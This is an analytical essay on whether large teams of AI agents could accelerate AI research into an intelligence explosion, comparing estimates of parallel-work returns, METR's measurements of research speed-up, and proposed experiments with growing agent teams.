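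He concludes that the switch from people to agents could raise the ceiling a lot, but mainly once. After that, the ceiling would have to keep rising as the population grew. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, newer models coordinated better than older ones, which gives some reason to hope that better models will raise the ceiling without much separate work on coordination. But building a game with 80 agents is very different from doing research with a million.

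Trammell proposes a direct test in which larger and larger groups of agents get the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Historical growth rates reflect both the inefficiency of working in parallel and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a short time limit would help separate the two. Researchers could see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work and whether better coordination tools keep larger groups productive.

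## How do these forecasts compare with measurements?

Most models of a software intelligence explosion either assume a value for λ or infer it from the history of human research. The first estimate of λ for teams of agents is well below the values in the most dramatic forecasts. But people also work less efficiently in large groups, and forecasts based on human history already allow for that, so a low λ for agents is weaker evidence against those forecasts than it seems.

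### Ord's estimate for agent teams

According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord estimates that a team of N GPT-5.6 Sol agents works N^λ times as fast as one agent, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. He considers this range in line with economists' estimates for human teams. At these values, 100 agents would finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use more agent-hours. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take the team 4 to 10 hours, or 400 to 1,000 agent-hours in total.

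| λ | Origin | Speed with 100 agents | With 10,000 | With a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ord, low end | 10 times | 100 times | 32,000 times |
| 0.7 | Ord, high end | 25 times | 630 times | 2 million times |
| 1 | Eth and Davidson's illustration | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 1.4 | Chan and colleagues | 630 times | 400,000 times | 4 trillion times |

The table shows what each value would imply if it held at every team size, which is doubtful for a billion agents. The highest value is the hardest to defend. In his paper on intelligence explosions, Ord caps λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

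Understanding AI doesn't say which tasks or team sizes Ord used, and both affect the answer. The two Fermat runs allow only a rough check, since the model also changed between them. The larger team's extra agents made it perhaps three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.3 to 0.5 if the earlier team had between 25 and 100 agents.

AI research might suit teams better than this. Understanding AI points out that the teams tested at Microsoft and Berkeley helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, which describes a lot of AI research. An agent that tries to make training faster can time the result. Checking whether a new research question is worth pursuing is much harder, so λ could be high for one part of research and low for another.

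### Naam's comparison

Naam compares the gains from larger teams in experiments on hard problems with the gains the explosion models predict from adding researchers. He finds that the models predict much larger gains at 100 agents, and gains orders of magnitude larger when he extends the curves to a billion. He attributes the gap to the models' assumption that gains follow a power law, when gains on hard problems are logarithmic or weaker.

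Logarithmic returns would be too weak to keep progress accelerating. Suppose that research starts at a speed of 10 units and that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents. Each doubling of agents adds 3 units of speed, but each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 20 percent harder. At first speed grows faster than difficulty, so the third doubling takes 10 percent less time than the first. But each 3-unit gain is a smaller percentage increase than the last, while difficulty keeps growing by 20 percent. The seventh doubling takes 7 percent longer than the first, and the eleventh takes 55 percent longer. Even with these weak returns, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient before the eleventh doubling begins.

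However, Naam's comparison can miss gains in speed, and the λ in the models describes how fast research goes. He accepts that extra agents help with speed, and OpenAI advertises the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6, which coordinates several agents, as a way to finish complex tasks faster. Suppose 100 agents reach a score in 2 hours that one agent reaches in 50. They are 25 times as fast, the top of Ord's range, but if neither ever gets a higher score, a graph of final scores will show no gain. The Opus 5.5 results look partly like this, because smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

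Naam could reply that speed isn't enough, because he expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs and doubts that more copies will supply them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics current models do best, where persistence yields many easy gains that people have missed.

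At least one research problem has worked the way Patel describes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 made training 33 times as fast. That averages a little over 4 percent each. Many agents can contribute to a project that advances in small steps. However, some of these steps may have depended on outside ideas that were breakthroughs when they first appeared.

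Test scores can also make agents look better at research than they are. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives more detail on the two papers by agents that human reviewers marked 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions from two unpublished papers. They finished the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They were bad at judging the standard for publication and at abandoning failed approaches, and they responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. More copies of the agents could have done the engineering sooner, but they would probably have had the same poor judgement.

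### Does a low λ rule out an explosion?

An estimate of r from history already includes the inefficiency of human teams. If software efficiency doubled 1.2 times for each doubling of research effort, it did so while researchers were duplicating work and waiting for each other. What matters is whether agents are worse at working in parallel than people were. Since r = λ/β, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find whoever is looking for them:

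r for agents = r from human history × (λ for agents / λ for people)

Suppose that λ for people is 0.6, the middle of Ord's range:

| r from human history | r if agents' λ is 0.5 | r if agents' λ is 0.7 | Agents' λ needed for r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.32 |

If agents have about the same λ as people, as Ord thinks, the estimates of r don't change. Someone who expected an explosion because r was 1.9 could accept Ord's whole range and still expect one. His estimate weakens forecasts about timing more. For example, Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up would take about twice as long if λ were 0.6.

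Some forecasters have proposed a λ as low as 0.2 to 0.4 for AI research. A value of 0.2 would mean that one average engineer working at four times normal speed could match a company of a thousand such engineers, which is hard to believe. At 0.4, the one engineer would have to work at 16 times normal speed, which is easier to believe but still seems low.

However, λ may not stay the same as teams grow. The historical estimates come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually, whereas automation could multiply it a thousandfold at once. If λ were 0.6 up to 10,000 agents and further agents added nothing, a million agents would be about 250 times as fast as one. If λ stayed at 0.6 beyond 10,000 agents, they would be about 4,000 times as fast. A measurement on 100 agents could be the same in both cases.

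This is the strongest part of Naam's case, because flattening returns to team size would prevent an explosion even if small teams of agents worked as well as human ones. Wang and colleagues' teams of 100, for example, did worse than their teams of 64. But a company could split its million agents into many teams working on different problems. The λ for a whole research programme could therefore be higher than the λ for one team, at least until the company runs out of promising problems.

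### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Naam also cites internal OpenAI figures. By his account, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, far below Ord's range.

The exponent may be low partly because agents did almost none of the work at the start. Suppose they initially did half a percent of the work needed to run experiments, and people did the rest. If the agents' contribution grew 124-fold with no diminishing returns, the total would rise from 1 to 0.995 + 0.005 × 124, or about 1.6. The figures therefore fit both an exponent of 0.1 for all work and linear returns to agents. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the agents' initial share.

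OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 suggests that the starting point was indeed low. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Agents' internal token use grew about 22-fold over the same period. These figures measure different things from Naam's 124, so they neither confirm nor contradict it. OpenAI cautioned that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

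The number of experiments is also a poor measure of what the agents contributed. Each experiment needs chips, so if the supply of chips per researcher barely grew, each researcher couldn't run many more experiments of a given size, however good the agents were. Researchers may have run larger experiments or chosen better ones, or they may just as easily have spent many of the extra tokens on code that nobody used. The 1.6-fold increase fits the view that compute limits research, but agents getting in each other's way could also explain why it wasn't larger.

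### Has AI research sped up?

METR measured the pace of AI progress at Anthropic directly, so it didn't have to estimate research progress from tokens or test scores. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access. The November 2026 study concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, quotes this main finding.

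METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Noahpinion summarises Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published two months earlier, as arguing, among other things, that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. A 1.8-fold speedup is large and counts against that argument.

Outsiders can't check the result properly, because it relies on Anthropic's own index of capability and on data that the company removed from the public version. Critics also point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but more compute for experiments or for running agents could still explain it. Extra compute for agents is hard to separate from help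 by AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than before, so they think ideas are probably getting harder to find.

A doubling also falls far short of a self-sustaining explosion. Naam estimates that the effect of AI on AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which put the effect at 9 percent per index point and the threshold at 15 percent. Both are rough calibrations of different models, and their wide disagreement suggests that neither deserves much weight.

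Noam Brown thinks a hundredfold speed-up of AI research is unlikely any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold one. If λ is in Ord's range, a threefold speed-up would take 5 to 9 times as many researchers, and a hundredfold one would take about 700 to 10,000 times as many. Some forecasters expect populations of agents larger than that within a few years, so diminishing returns to parallel work can't by themselves explain Brown's doubt about a hundredfold speed-up.

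Waiting for experiments could explain it. If experiments take up a third of a project's time and agents can't shorten them, even an unlimited number of agents can make the project at most three times as fast. For a hundredfold speed-up, the part that agents can't shorten would have to be 1 percent or less of the original time. More efficient training would loosen these limits, but any remaining wait would take up a larger share of the project's time as the thinking gets faster.

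METR's result doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from the number of agents. Anthropic's models improved a lot over the same period, and one better agent may have helped a researcher more than ten of the older ones. To estimate λ from Anthropic's progress, METR would have to know how many agents the company ran and what the same number of agents would have achieved with the older models.

### What past forecasts can test

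Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as Naam himself points out, and he accepts that he could be the next to do so.

AI's progress in mathematics shows how quickly a sceptical forecast can go out of date. In another passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, three years before the Navier–Stokes proof.

This record is a reason to be careful with arguments that AI progress must soon slow down, including Naam's. But a forecast of AI capabilities doesn't test a claim about the number of agents. Models can start solving harder problems because each instance gets better, thinks for longer or works in a team, so two people who disagreed about λ could both have been surprised by the Navier–Stokes proof.

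A forecast about the number of agents would have to keep the model the same. For example, forecasters could predict how much faster 1,000 agents will finish a job than 100 agents running the same model. The larger team would be three to five times as fast if λ is in Ord's range and 25 times as fast if λ has Chan and colleagues' value, so even a fairly rough test could distinguish the two estimates.

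### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell's proposed test could measure this directly. It gives larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on one problem, such as NanoGPT, whose training speed is easy to measure.

Each group should start from the same version of the program. Researchers could also record how long each group takes to reach the same improvement, so that a large team doesn't look worse because it got further and met harder problems. If one agent takes 100 hours to make training 1 percent faster and 100 agents take 10 hours, λ is 0.5.

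METR (2026) tested single agents on NanoGPT to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. It used interviews with two of the project's main contributors and estimates by an AI model to conclude that each further 1 percent speedup costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

METR then let six models work on the program separately, with a limit of $10,000 per run, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent. The project's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

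These results show how hard it would be to measure λ on a problem that people have already worked on for two years. Suppose a team of 100 agents makes training 10 percent faster in a fixed period, and a single agent's true gain is between 0.5 and 2 percent. If the percentages measure progress fairly, λ could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. To narrow this range, researchers would need many repeated runs or an earlier version of the program with more room for improvement. But the solutions for an earlier version may be in newer models' training data.

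Wang and colleagues came close to Trammell's design when they gave teams of up to 100 agents the same amount of time on the same problems. The teams' scores can't be converted into a value of λ, but their records show some of the coordination he wants to study. In their shared forum, agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored. On one task, Borden Source Inversion, an agent announced an experiment before running it, and 88 percent of its teammates then adopted the practice, which lets agents avoid repeating each other's experiments.

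More organisation could also lower scores. On the same task, teams of ten without a manager averaged 76.5, while the best of ten teams with a manager scored 68.4. An experiment that used only managed teams could therefore find a low λ because of how the researchers organised the agents. To find out how well agents can work in parallel, researchers would have to try several arrangements at every team size.

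That would be expensive. At METR's limit of $10,000 per agent, a single run could cost $1 million with 100 agents and $10 million with 1,000, not counting repeat runs. Shorter runs or cheaper models would cost less, but a cheaper model might coordinate worse than the models companies would use for research.
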